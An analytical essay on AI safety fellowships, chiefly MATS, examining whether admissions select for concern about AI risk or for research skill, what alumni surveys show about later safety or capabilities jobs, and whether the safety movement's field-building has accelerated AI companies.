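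More surprisingly, applicants with a long list of past activities hardly did better than others. They should have done noticeably better if mentors mainly wanted members of their own movement. The form asked which kinds of courses, programmes and organisations applicants had been involved with. A fault in the form mixed up the follow-up questions about courses and research programmes, but the count of activities did not use those answers. Connections may still have helped through references. According to the overview, a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted success better than any other type of reference. Such a referee can vouch for an applicant's research as well as their commitment.

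### Belief, knowledge or skill

MATS groups the risk ranking under "mission alignment" and uses it to help judge whether applicants have the right reasons for working on AI safety. But someone could score 95 without being afraid of AI. An applicant who has read the standard introductions knows which dangers safety researchers put first and can reproduce the order without agreeing with it, as a chatbot probably could too. Still, Field found that people who are more familiar with safety ideas tend to worry more, so a test of knowledge would also partly measure belief.

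The risk-ranking score might also reflect skill, if people who follow the field closely tend to be better researchers. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* partly tests this. Among 791 finalists on the empirical track, of whom mentors ranked 147, the skills score alone had an AUC of 0.678, and adding the risk-ranking score raised it to 0.705. If risk rankings reflected only the skills MATS had already measured, adding them should not have helped. But the margin of error on the gain runs from slightly below zero to 0.062, so there may have been no gain. The data allow no closer comparison of applicants who have similar skills but see the risks differently.

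It is also unclear whether anyone used the score to choose people. It was not part of the skills score, and the analysis does not show that mentors saw it. Mentors could have noticed applicants' views in essays or interviews and favoured the ones they shared, or they could have picked people with relevant experience who turned out to have conventional views about risk. The language model that did the first screening had applicants' statements about their motivation, so it may have rejected some people because their statements were weak.

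MATS could test these explanations by removing everything about AI risk from a random half of the applications before mentors read them. If mentors still ranked high scorers more often than low scorers in that half, they would have to be responding to something else, such as research experience. If they did not, applicants' views or knowledge of risk would be the likelier cause.

MATS has long wanted applicants who are motivated by AI safety. Kidd, who has helped run the programme since 2022, wrote in an early description that the ideal candidate would have technical research experience, a grounding in alignment and a strong wish to reduce global catastrophic risk. In the round before summer 2026, reviewers gave applicants an explicit score for "AI safety motivation". The overview recommends keeping the risk-ranking question because it takes little effort and screens effectively, and the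 analysis cites an internal memo in which Chris Ackerman calls for stricter filtering on commitment to safety. For the autumn 2026 round, according to *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, the first form required a résumé, references and two essays covering past work and the applicant's thinking about AI safety.

### How mentors rate fellows' motivation

Mentors also judge motivation after fellows arrive. In winter 2023–24 they rated how committed each fellow was to reducing AI risk. A 5 out of 10 meant the fellow was partly motivated but liable to switch to something else if safety work became too inconvenient. The median rating was 8, and 85% of fellows got at least 6. This scale is closer to the mission premium in the job-choice rule than a survey question about the probability of extinction is, because it reflects what a fellow might sacrifice.

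Kidd cited these ratings in 2024 to answer a worry that fellows wanted jobs at frontier companies for the money and status. A critic objected that many of the mentors worked at such companies, or closely with them, and so were badly placed to judge whether someone else was making that choice for good reasons.

Kidd then split the ratings by the mentor's employer. Mentors at frontier companies gave an average of 7.3 and rated 78% of their fellows at 6 or above. Other mentors gave an average of 8.0 and rated 90% that high. Of the fellows rated 5 or below, 63% had a mentor at a frontier company, compared with 27% of the rest. Kidd suggested that company mentors were stricter judges, or had less committed fellows, or both. The critic thought it much more likely that their fellows were less committed. If so, fellows were sorting themselves by commitment within a programme that had admitted all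 of them to do safety research. But fellows mostly get ratings only from their own mentor, so it is hard to tell a strict mentor from an uncommitted fellow.

Later ratings have the further weakness that they don't clearly separate commitment from research ability. Mentors now score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", but the four scores rise and fall together, with a single factor accounting for 60–70% of the variation. Good researchers may really be more committed, but it is more likely that a mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments also thinks well of the fellow's motives.

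Mentors' ratings are also difficult to predict from applications. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from the application form explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in overall ratings in three successive cohorts. For the second and third cohorts, this information included reviewers' scores for safety motivation. The analysis covered fewer than 70 fellows per cohort, and small samples tend to inflate such figures. However, rejected applicants never get ratings, so the study could miss a trait that matters a great deal but that nearly every fellow shares. The summer 2026 fellows had only just started when the analysis appeared, so nobody yet knew whether those with high risk-ranking scores would be more committed.

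### Selecting for concern or for skill

In November 2025, Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* on the forum LessWrong started an argument about whom MATS should admit. Kidd said the standard had risen with every round for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the typical participant had obviously got worse. He said half the participants finished the programme unable to really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He added that they might be better at machine learning than the early fellows, but they contributed less to the field.

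Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong, but agreed that fellows probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than fellows had three years earlier. Kidd considered this an improvement. Most mentors wanted people who could carry out research well. MATS had repeatedly offered workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but few fellows had taken much interest. Many of the mentors whom Habryka respected also believed that people could learn strategy on the job.

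Habryka agreed that people often can, but worried about recruiting people who did not care deeply about existential risk, since the best-paid and most prestigious jobs in machine learning are at the companies he holds responsible for the danger. The disagreement was largely about whether training can give fellows that concern as well as an understanding of strategy. If it can, it makes sense to admit the best researchers, but if it cannot, a programme that ignores motives may be training staff for capabilities teams. The next section examines records of alumni jobs, which bear on this worry.

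Even if its leaders agreed with Habryka, MATS could not decide alone how much weight to give applicants' concern about AI risk, because it leaves most of the choice of fellows to mentors. On Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd described a "chain of trust" in which expert advisers help choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. MATS turned down about 80% of the 275 people who applied to be mentors for one summer programme. Mentors want different things from a fellow, so MATS also affects how much that concern counts when it chooses mentors and the research topics that come with them.

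Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and MATS mentor, disagreed with both sides. Ngo did not think concern about existential risk was a key test for technical researchers, and looked instead for people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works. Concern is sometimes a sign of that wish, but Ngo warned against confusing the two. Most projects at a recent display of fellows' work seemed shallow to Ngo. Fellows had only three months and needed something to show employers. So when choosing fellows for the latest round, Ngo favoured people who would be happy to think without producing much visible work.

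Habryka then qualified the comments about caring, saying they applied to people whom Lightcone, and perhaps other organisations with a similar mission, would want to hire. Habryka held the view much less strongly for the field as a whole, and could imagine being excited about a programme devoted to understanding intelligence.

#### A proposed test of understanding

Simon Lermen, who had attended MATS in its fourth and eighth cohorts, called Habryka's claim about half the fellows "sadly somewhat true". His own observations support it only in part. Some fellows in the eighth cohort seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. When he polled them about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a significant minority seemed to have preordered it.

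Lermen proposed that applicants answer some basic questions without the internet or a language model. They would explain why a system trained by reward might develop a drive for power, and why training might give an AI strange and unpredictable preferences. They would also say, with reasons, whether something smarter than people would be very dangerous and whether there will be only one critical attempt at alignment. Lermen also wanted the MATS website to state plainly that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who saw the fellowship as a line on a CV.

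The last two questions invite a sceptical answer, so a well-read sceptic could pass. This would test understanding better than the risk-ranking score, which is lower for anyone who departs from the reference order. But graders who think the danger is obvious might not mark a sceptic fairly.

One commenter replied that people can do excellent work on existential risk without believing in it, for example by building software tools for alignment researchers. This commenter said that senior researchers already had more good ideas than they could carry out, and needed people with strong technical skills. Another answered that someone who doesn't care about the risk will take the highest-paid job, which will not be building tools for alignment research. The first commenter pointed out that people also work for pride or curiosity. The second commenter thought that building more powerful AI would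 satisfy both more easily.

Under the job-choice rule, the second commenter's claim was that only concern about risk gives people a mission premium large enough to outweigh the pay gap. That is too strong, since some scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, and safety research may offer comparable attractions. The claim is more plausible when applied to a growing pay gap, because researchers motivated by curiosity can move to a capabilities team and still satisfy it.

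The first commenter eventually agreed in part, saying that mentors tend to choose whoever will finish the current project, whereas MATS ought to care what fellows do for the rest of their careers. With a hundred applicants for each place, the commenter said, MATS could select for motivation without giving up much skill. The actual ratio in summer 2026 was about 18 to one, which leaves less room to do this. The commenter still expected applicants to find Lermen's questions easy to game.

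### What the falling acceptance rate means

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. Kidd cited these rates as evidence that standards had risen, along with mentors' ratings, fellows' later jobs and scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test.

Habryka drew the opposite conclusion from the falling acceptance rate, arguing that as a fellowship gains prestige, more people study what its selectors reward and shape their applications to match. Habryka would expect the rate to fall if more applicants were doing this, and a rising rate would have counted against that view. When someone else pointed out that a lower rate doesn't by itself prove that quality had held up, Kidd agreed and said the figure was only meant to help give the full picture.

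A made-up example shows how both could be right. Suppose 90 people apply, 60 of them worried about existential risk, and 30 are admitted on skill alone. If skill is unrelated to worry, about 20 of the 30 will be worried. A few years later, 2,000 people apply, 500 of them worried, and 86 are admitted by the same rule. The acceptance rate has fallen from 33% to 4.3%, so the fellows are probably much more skilled. But only about 21 of them are worried, which is a quarter of the fellows, down from two-thirds. One LessWrong commenter suggested that something like this had happened, because the people who had cared about AI safety for years had mostly applied to the early rounds.

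Selection methods do not seem to have changed enough between 2022 and 2025 to explain a large shift in who got in. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the announcement for the first open round, told applicants to answer questions that each mentor had written. *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the announcement for summer 2025, gave most weight to mentors' questions and relevant research experience. However, the mentors had changed, and what they were looking for may have changed too.

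The 2026 analysis gives neither side much support. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares mentors' average ratings for the four cohorts before summer 2026, which were 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10. Only the first three existed when Kidd and Habryka argued, and they show neither a steady rise nor a steady fall. CodeSignal looks like a poor measure of quality, since in three cohorts it helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. It may still matter more than that suggests, because people with the worst scores rarely got in, so few of them were rated.

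Habryka also objected to relying on mentors' ratings because they will go up, regardless of changes in concern about risk, if MATS recruits more mentors who care only about machine learning skill and then finds them skilled fellows. Kidd replied that this was basically correct, and welcomed it. Kidd also expected mentors to start valuing strategic knowledge more once AI could run more of the experiments.

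Averages may be the wrong thing to compare. Another commenter suggested that early cohorts, chosen more for interest in a niche subject, were slightly worse on average but more varied, and so produced more of the exceptional people who might account for most of a cohort's influence. This fits Lermen's recollection that the fourth cohort had a few people more impressive than almost anyone in the eighth, but also more people who were very incompetent.

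## Where safety fellows go afterwards

Most safety fellows whose later jobs are on record went on to do safety work, and few say they work on capabilities. This is some evidence against Habryka's worry that fellowships may be training staff for capabilities teams. But the records leave out at least half of the fellows, and those who left the field are probably the hardest to trace. The records also cannot show what fellows would have done without a fellowship.

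### The first four MATS programmes

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. About 49% of respondents had a job or internship in alignment or in control, the attempt to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. The others included a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

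The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not answer. If those 85 could have been doing anything, the survey only sets limits on the true shares:

| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who reported this work | 56 | 1 |
| Share of all alumni if no non-respondent did it | 56 of 157 (36%) | 1 of 157 (0.6%) |
| Share of all alumni if every non-respondent did it | 141 of 157 (90%) | 86 of 157 (55%) |

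The extremes are unlikely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work in alignment, the share for all alumni would be 57%. That is still a majority, but well below the 78% among respondents, and the survey contains no evidence for choosing one assumption about non-respondents over another.

A correction to the survey report shows how much a few replies can change the capabilities figure. MATS first listed five alumni in capabilities jobs, then removed two who had not finished the programme in the period covered. Two of the remaining three had first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Counting them would raise the share in capabilities from 1.4% to at most 4%. MATS does not say how many replies came late in total, so it is unclear whether people in capabilities were slower to answer than everyone else.

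The three also described quite different jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another did "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic, and the third worked with start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Judged by main aim, only the first job is clearly capabilities work. The alumni chose the label themselves, and others with similar jobs may have chosen a different one.

### Fellows who could not get the jobs they wanted

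MATS has a more detailed record of a smaller group. After the winter 2023–24 programme, 36 fellows continued their research for another four months, and MATS followed up 18 of them about five months after that. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and the other three had not found a job.

Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to do so and succeeded. One did get a technical job at a frontier company, though not in safety. In a survey of 16 fellows near the end of the extension, at least 60% worried about having enough experience for technical roles. Some pointed out that leading companies asked for three to five years of engineering work. Fellows from outside the United States also worried about visas. Five months later, six of the 18 were doing independent research, several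 while looking for a permanent job.

Mentors had given these fellows' cohort a median rating of 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, so a shortage of suitable jobs better explains why some of them were not in safety than a lack of concern does. Some apparently had neither of the two offers that the job-choice rule assumes. A fellow with no safety offer may take a capabilities job while still caring about safety, and an alumni survey would not distinguish that fellow from one who had lost interest.

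Demand has grown since then. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution around the start of 2026, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR AI, a non-profit, was doubling. Hiring managers told MATS that they found it extremely hard to hire. Fast-growing teams had money for more staff but wanted people who could soon lead research and manage others. Fellows who have done only one short project often cannot do this, so safety jobs can go unfilled while safety fellows are unemployed.

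MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. In its recruitment notice for the round after summer 2025, it gave that figure for alumni who had graduated before 2025. It also said that more than 200 alumni worked at organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. That total combines frontier companies, a government body and non-profits, so it doesn't show how many fellows joined the companies. MATS repeated the 80% figure in its notice for summer 2026, in which it counted 446 fellows so far.

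### An alumni survey with unreliable employer figures

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It analysed 106 of them in the same set of short studies that covered the summer 2026 admissions. The results can't be used to tell how many alumni work at frontier companies, though the survey ought to show this.

A table in the analysis by MATS lists the share of respondents in each cohort at an AI safety organisation and the share at a frontier company. Across all cohorts, this comes to 101 of the 106 respondents at a safety organisation and 86 at a frontier company, so at least 81 would have to be at both. Some overlap is possible if MATS counted a company such as Anthropic in both columns. But the written conclusions give the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+", while the table lists between 83% and 100% for every cohort.

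Another reason to doubt the column for frontier companies is that it puts all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 there. Cohort 8.1 is the extension of MATS's summer 2025 programme. The extension can barely have started when the survey went out, so most of these people were presumably still fellows. Perhaps the analysis counted a mentor's employer as the fellow's, or treated any answer to a question about companies as a yes. Either way, the column doesn't show that most MATS fellows end up at frontier companies.

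The analysis is also inconsistent about how MATS helped. The text says that connections and a stronger résumé dominated, and that alumni named skills less often. In the table, skills come first:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
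| Other | 6 |

The text is defensible only if it counts the résumé, connections and references as one group, which received 75 of the 126 mentions. In the 2024 survey, alumni who had got past a first job interview also named skills (49%) more often than credentials employers could recognise (38%). A fellowship that teaches skills can add researchers to the labour market, whereas one that mainly supplies credentials helps employers find researchers who were already capable.

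### Alumni of nine fellowships

Chris Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships and found that about 80% had jobs in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters calls this the largest alumni dataset in the field. MATS accounted for 218 of the people, and the others included people from governance fellowships. Clay used AI tools to extract people's jobs, then judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each job was in AI safety. Clay considers the 80% figure a rough indication.

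The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, because many people do not mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has left AI safety has less reason to advertise a fellowship in it, so the missing alumni probably include more leavers. Some senior safety researchers may also omit it to avoid unsolicited messages. If the missing alumni could again be doing anything, the limits are as wide as before:

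| Group | In safety work, among those traced | Share of group missing | Possible share in safety, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four MATS programmes | 78% | 54% | 36–90% |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 61% full time | 50% | 31–81% |
| Nine fellowships | about 80% | half to two-thirds | 27–93% |

The 2024 survey and Clay's dataset both produced figures close to 80%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both are likely to miss people who drifted away, and Clay's profiles probably include many of the same MATS alumni.

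A reader of Clay's results asked how many fellows worked for frontier companies, at which ones and in what roles, calling this the biggest unanswered question. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647, or 4.5%, were at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. This is the most useful figure on Habryka's worry, but it could include people in policy, security or sales, and it leaves out fellows on the companies' safety teams. Clay has not published a breakdown by company and role, which is needed to tell whether alumni at a particular company tend to stay in safety or move towards building the models.

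The dataset is better evidence on how people move between fellowships. Of the 647 fellows, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. MATS fellows were more likely to have done another one before (15.1%) than after (6.9%). The pattern was reversed at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge (9.5% before, 20.2% after). Some people therefore use one fellowship to prepare for another. On average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS.

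These repeat fellows make placement figures harder to interpret because two programmes can each count the same person's eventual job as a success. Repetition is also an unclear sign of belief, since a person who accepts one temporary post after another may care a great deal about safety or may simply have failed to get a permanent job.

### Fellowships run by AI companies

Frontier companies have begun to run their own safety fellowships. Anthropic announced a pilot for 10 to 15 people, with the first cohort due to start in March 2025. Fellows would spend six months on safety research with Anthropic mentors but would not be employees. The company mainly wanted to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety. It accepted people new to the field if they had exceptional technical ability and were committed to, or interested in, safe AI.

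In a later advertisement, reposted on a job board, Anthropic said that more than 40% of the first cohort had joined the company full time. That was about five to seven people if the cohort was the planned size. The programme has since grown to more than 200 fellows in total. On its page for the cohort starting in January 2027, Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later worked full time on AI safety at the company. It does not say how many of the 200 were in past cohorts, so the number of people it hired cannot be calculated from the percentage.

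The 35% conversion rate is remarkably high compared with that of the 2024 MATS fellows, most of whom wanted a job at a frontier company and failed to get one. But it reflects screening by Anthropic and self-selection by applicants as well as any training. Anthropic chooses the fellows, suggests the projects and watches the work for months before deciding whom to hire. People who object to working for Anthropic are also unlikely to apply.

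The figure also doesn't show how long the recruits stay in safety, because it covers only the job they took after the fellowship, and staff can change teams. Showing whether company fellowships supply capabilities teams in the long run would require Anthropic to report what each cohort was doing two or three years later.

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot in April 2026, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. External researchers receive a stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors, but no access to the company's internal systems. The fellowship's priorities include ethics and privacy as well as the supervision of AI agents and severe misuse, so it may attract people who would not describe themselves as worried about existential risk. The first fellows have not finished, so there are no outcomes yet.

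Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where OpenAI's fellows can work, also runs its own fellowship, Astra. More than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page.

### What fellows would have done anyway

A placement rate of 80% would be evidence that a fellowship works if most of its fellows would not otherwise have gone into safety work. But fellowships choose applicants who already want to work on safety and are good at research, and such people might have found safety jobs on their own.

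Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's. None had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants or any other non-participants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants.

Participants' answers are some evidence of a programme's effect. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. One alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without it. A founder may well know how the founding team met. But MATS combined the "possibly" and "probably" answers, and "possibly" could mean a small chance. People are also bad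 at judging what they would have done otherwise, especially when they are grateful for how things turned out.

In the same survey, however, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part for nothing, although fellows received $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have reached alignment research anyway, so MATS may be reporting how well it selects people as the effect of its program. The argument is sound for motivation but weaker for ability and access, because someone eager to do unpaid research may still have no mentor, publication or reference. Several committed, trained fellows in the 2024 extension still did not get the jobs they wanted.

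A fellowship can also change how committed people are to safety after they join. One MATS alumnus said they would probably be less committed to a safety career without the community they found there. Another came away feeling that they did not belong in AI safety, and said this had slowed their involvement. Nobody has counted how often each happens.

Even if a fellowship gets someone a job, the field gains a researcher only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows go into safety, and 60 of them would have done so anyway, so the fellowship changed 20 careers. If employers could have filled 15 of those 20 jobs with equally good people, the field has gained five researchers. The published placement rate would be 80% whether the field gained five researchers or 80.

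Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to maximize its effect on who gets hired. MATS picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably take a better-paid and more prestigious safety job instead if they could get one. Their choice of MATS therefore shows that it was their best option at the time, but not how much worse their second-best option was. Speed is a benefit if advanced AI arrives soon, and in the 2024 survey 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

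Fellowships may also help employers even when fellows learn little. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that MATS tries to give fellows credibility through its selection process, a reference from a senior researcher and a published result. An employer who trusts those signals spends less time looking for candidates because the fellowship has done part of the screening. The fellowship's admissions criteria then influence who gets safety jobs across the field.

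More evidence may exist. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never made the investigations public.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposes following up applicants close to the admission cutoff. If a programme scores applicants and admits everyone above a certain mark, the people just above and below it should be very similar in skill and motivation. A large difference in how many work in safety 18 months later would then probably be due to the fellowship. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Programmes already have the scores, and LinkedIn and publication records would supply many of the outcomes. Thomas-Walters notes, however, that programmes would need consent or another legal basis to reuse the applications.

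The method relies on selectors being unable to rank similar applicants precisely. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers and revised the ratings in hindsight. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Comparing fellows with similar applicants who were turned down can greatly reduce a fellowship's apparent effect, as research in biomedicine has shown. In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) studied postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Among all applicants from 1996 to 2008, 19.2% of those who won a fellowship later received a major independent research grant, compared with 8.8% of those who did not. When the researchers compared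 applicants with similar review scores and backgrounds, they estimated that the fellowship raised the chance of such a grant by only 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points. More than half of the 10.4-point gap therefore seems to reflect existing differences between the winners and the other applicants. If safety fellowships are similar, their placement rates greatly exaggerate their effect, though a fellowship that introduces people to a new field might make more difference than one for scientists already established in theirs.

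The choice of outcome matters too. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won an NIH research grant with 623 who had narrowly missed one. The groups did not differ significantly beforehand on any of 11 measures, including earlier publications. The researchers estimated that a single near miss carried a 12.6% chance of permanently leaving the NIH system within a decade. Yet among the near-miss scientists who remained, 16.1% of papers from the first five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The departure of weaker scientists did not fully explain the difference.

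An evaluator who looked only at people still in AI safety could conclude that rejection was good for the field while overlooking everyone it had driven out. A useful study would have to trace the people who left and record whether they went into capabilities, policy or something unrelated.

#### Difficulties at MATS

A study could compare applicants just above and just below either of two MATS cutoffs, but neither cutoff is ideal. In summer 2026, roughly the top 600 applicants by score advanced to the final stage. Most finalists got no offer, so people just above that cutoff were only slightly more likely to become fellows than people just below it. Suppose one in ten of those just above it got a place, and a fellowship raises the chance of a safety job from 50% to 80%. The share with safety jobs would then differ by only three percentage points between the two groups. A study would need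 more than 4,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting that difference, and MATS had about 2,200 applicants in all.

The second line runs through each mentor's list, between the last person who got an offer and the first who did not. Mentors ranked 189 people that summer and MATS made about 120 offers, so roughly 70 people whom a mentor wanted did not get one. Researchers could detect a 30-point effect by directly comparing about 40 people on each side. Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take nearly 300 on each side, so they would have to combine several cohorts or programmes.

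Mentors' judgement is a problem for this comparison. Heggeness and colleagues rejected a regression discontinuity design for the NIH fellowships because staff decisions did not match the score ranking for about one application in eight. They think the same discretion rules out the method for NIH research grants, although Wang and colleagues found a similar citation advantage when they matched applicants on measured characteristics. A MATS mentor may place one applicant above another because of a conversation about AI risk that no score records. Applicants on either side of the line could then differ in beliefs that affect where they work.

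Some rejected applicants will reapply to MATS, and others will join Astra or another fellowship. If these applicants end up working in safety as often as MATS fellows do, that would show that MATS is replaceable, but not that fellowships in general are useless.

#### Objections from programme staff

A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, argued that the design compares the wrong people. The best three participants in a course of 15 may account for most of its impact, and nobody just below the admission line resembles them. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to applicants near the line. Neither had data on this. A comparison at the line would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it would be less useful for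 deciding whether the programme should exist.

Another commenter suggested admitting people by lottery from among the best applicants, which would remove the problem of judgement. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, that a worse cohort would be a serious loss if advanced AI is only a few years away, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. As Thomas-Walters noted, these objections do not apply to a study of past applicants, which would not affect mentors' choices. ML4Good has said it will aim to publish a comparison group, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants, for its next cohort.

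MATS could go further because its summer 2026 applicants also ranked the risks of AI. If it tracked the later jobs of both fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place, it could check whether applicants who shared its view of the risks went into safety even without the fellowship, and whether the fellowship kept those who did not share that view in safety work.

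## Whether the safety movement should supply AI companies

Fellowships are only the latest way the AI safety movement has supplied AI companies. Years before MATS existed, people who feared advanced AI helped DeepMind and OpenAI find money and staff, and they later did the same for Anthropic. Critics of field-building, the deliberate effort to bring people into AI safety through courses, fellowships, grants and career advice, say it has sped up the technology it set out to make safe. Field-building looks good by a wide margin in a simple head count of recruits, but a head count doesn't measure the effect of a few people who start companies.

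### Three companies with roots in the fear of AI

Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence before founding DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has also funded many safety organisations, was another early investor.

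In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Because Altman wrote it in private, it is better evidence of motive than a mission statement, and it shows rivalry as well as fear. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

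In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and took a seat on its board. The grant is unlikely to have got OpenAI started, as some critics say it did, since it came more than a year after the launch, when other donors had already pledged $1 billion. The safety movement's approval may have mattered more, because researchers worried about safety could take it as a sign that OpenAI was a respectable place to work.

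Anthropic depended much more on the movement's money. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 with colleagues who had also left OpenAI, and they promised to put more weight on safety. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also invested. A year later Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading donor to effective altruism, led a round of $580 million.

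According to the newsletter Ben's Bites, a New York Times history of the three companies concluded that many of their backers feared advanced AI but wanted the power to shape it. For them, worry about AI was a reason to build it, so fear of AI does not always steer people away from capabilities work.

### The argument over the movement's net effect

The latest round of the dispute began with Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building, argued that many of the people safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by recruiting others. Someone who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. Bergal acknowledged that field-building can do harm, for example by giving influence to people who make the field worse, but thought the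 benefits had been much larger. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so Bergal was partly judging the team's own record.

One commenter replied that all three companies were, in a loose sense, results of field-building. The commenter was not certain that they should count, but wrote that if they do, field-building has "probably been strongly net negative to date".

Habryka, who criticised MATS's admissions, defended field-building only in part. He found it plausible that the net effect had been bad, but argued that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must credit it just as broadly for its benefits. The movement has a long public record of taking the danger seriously for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few places people turn to for ideas about what to do. Habryka thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

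Bergal largely agreed, and added that without the movement the world would have gained little time and understood the danger less. Bergal also expected field-building to speed up AI much less in future than it had before, because so much money and interest now come from people who aren't worried about catastrophe.

Habryka is right that the same standard should apply to the movement's benefits and harms. But some of the public awareness counted among the benefits came from the companies themselves. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction and company chiefs called for a slowdown. If the movement helped create these companies, it cannot take full credit for warnings that their products made necessary. Still, chief executives who talk openly about extinction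 have made campaigners' work easier, and founders without roots in the movement might have kept quiet.

Supplying the companies may also bring money back to the movement. Another commenter expected Anthropic's staff to donate a great deal of money to AI safety soon, which would make capable people the scarce resource and strengthen the case for recruiting them. But these donors' wealth comes from shares in a company that builds frontier models, so their interests are mixed.

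People in the movement had argued about this for years. A commenter on a 2023 link post by Akash, a forum user, wrote that the safety community had created the race to build AGI. The commenter pointed out that ChatGPT had given investors a convincing reason to invest heavily in AI, and that a professor at Peking University had just urged China to commit fully to beating the United States. In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world* (2023), a loosely worded dialogue between members of Lightcone, one of them described a deep sense that the movement would do a lot of damage.

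By 2026 Habryka was complaining more specifically that some field-building undermines the rest. He was wary of programmes that mostly send people to places where they have an incentive to build more powerful AI or to gain power themselves, and he favoured work that puts people in a position to help others understand what is happening. By this test, a fellowship that sends people to frontier companies should be judged separately from a course that teaches journalists about AI.

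### Counting recruits

Another commenter defended field-building with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people do capabilities research and 1,000 do safety research, a ratio of 10:1. If MATS then sends 500 people into each, the ratio becomes 10,500 to 1,500, or 7:1. The commenter considered this much better, even though half the recruits had gone into capabilities.

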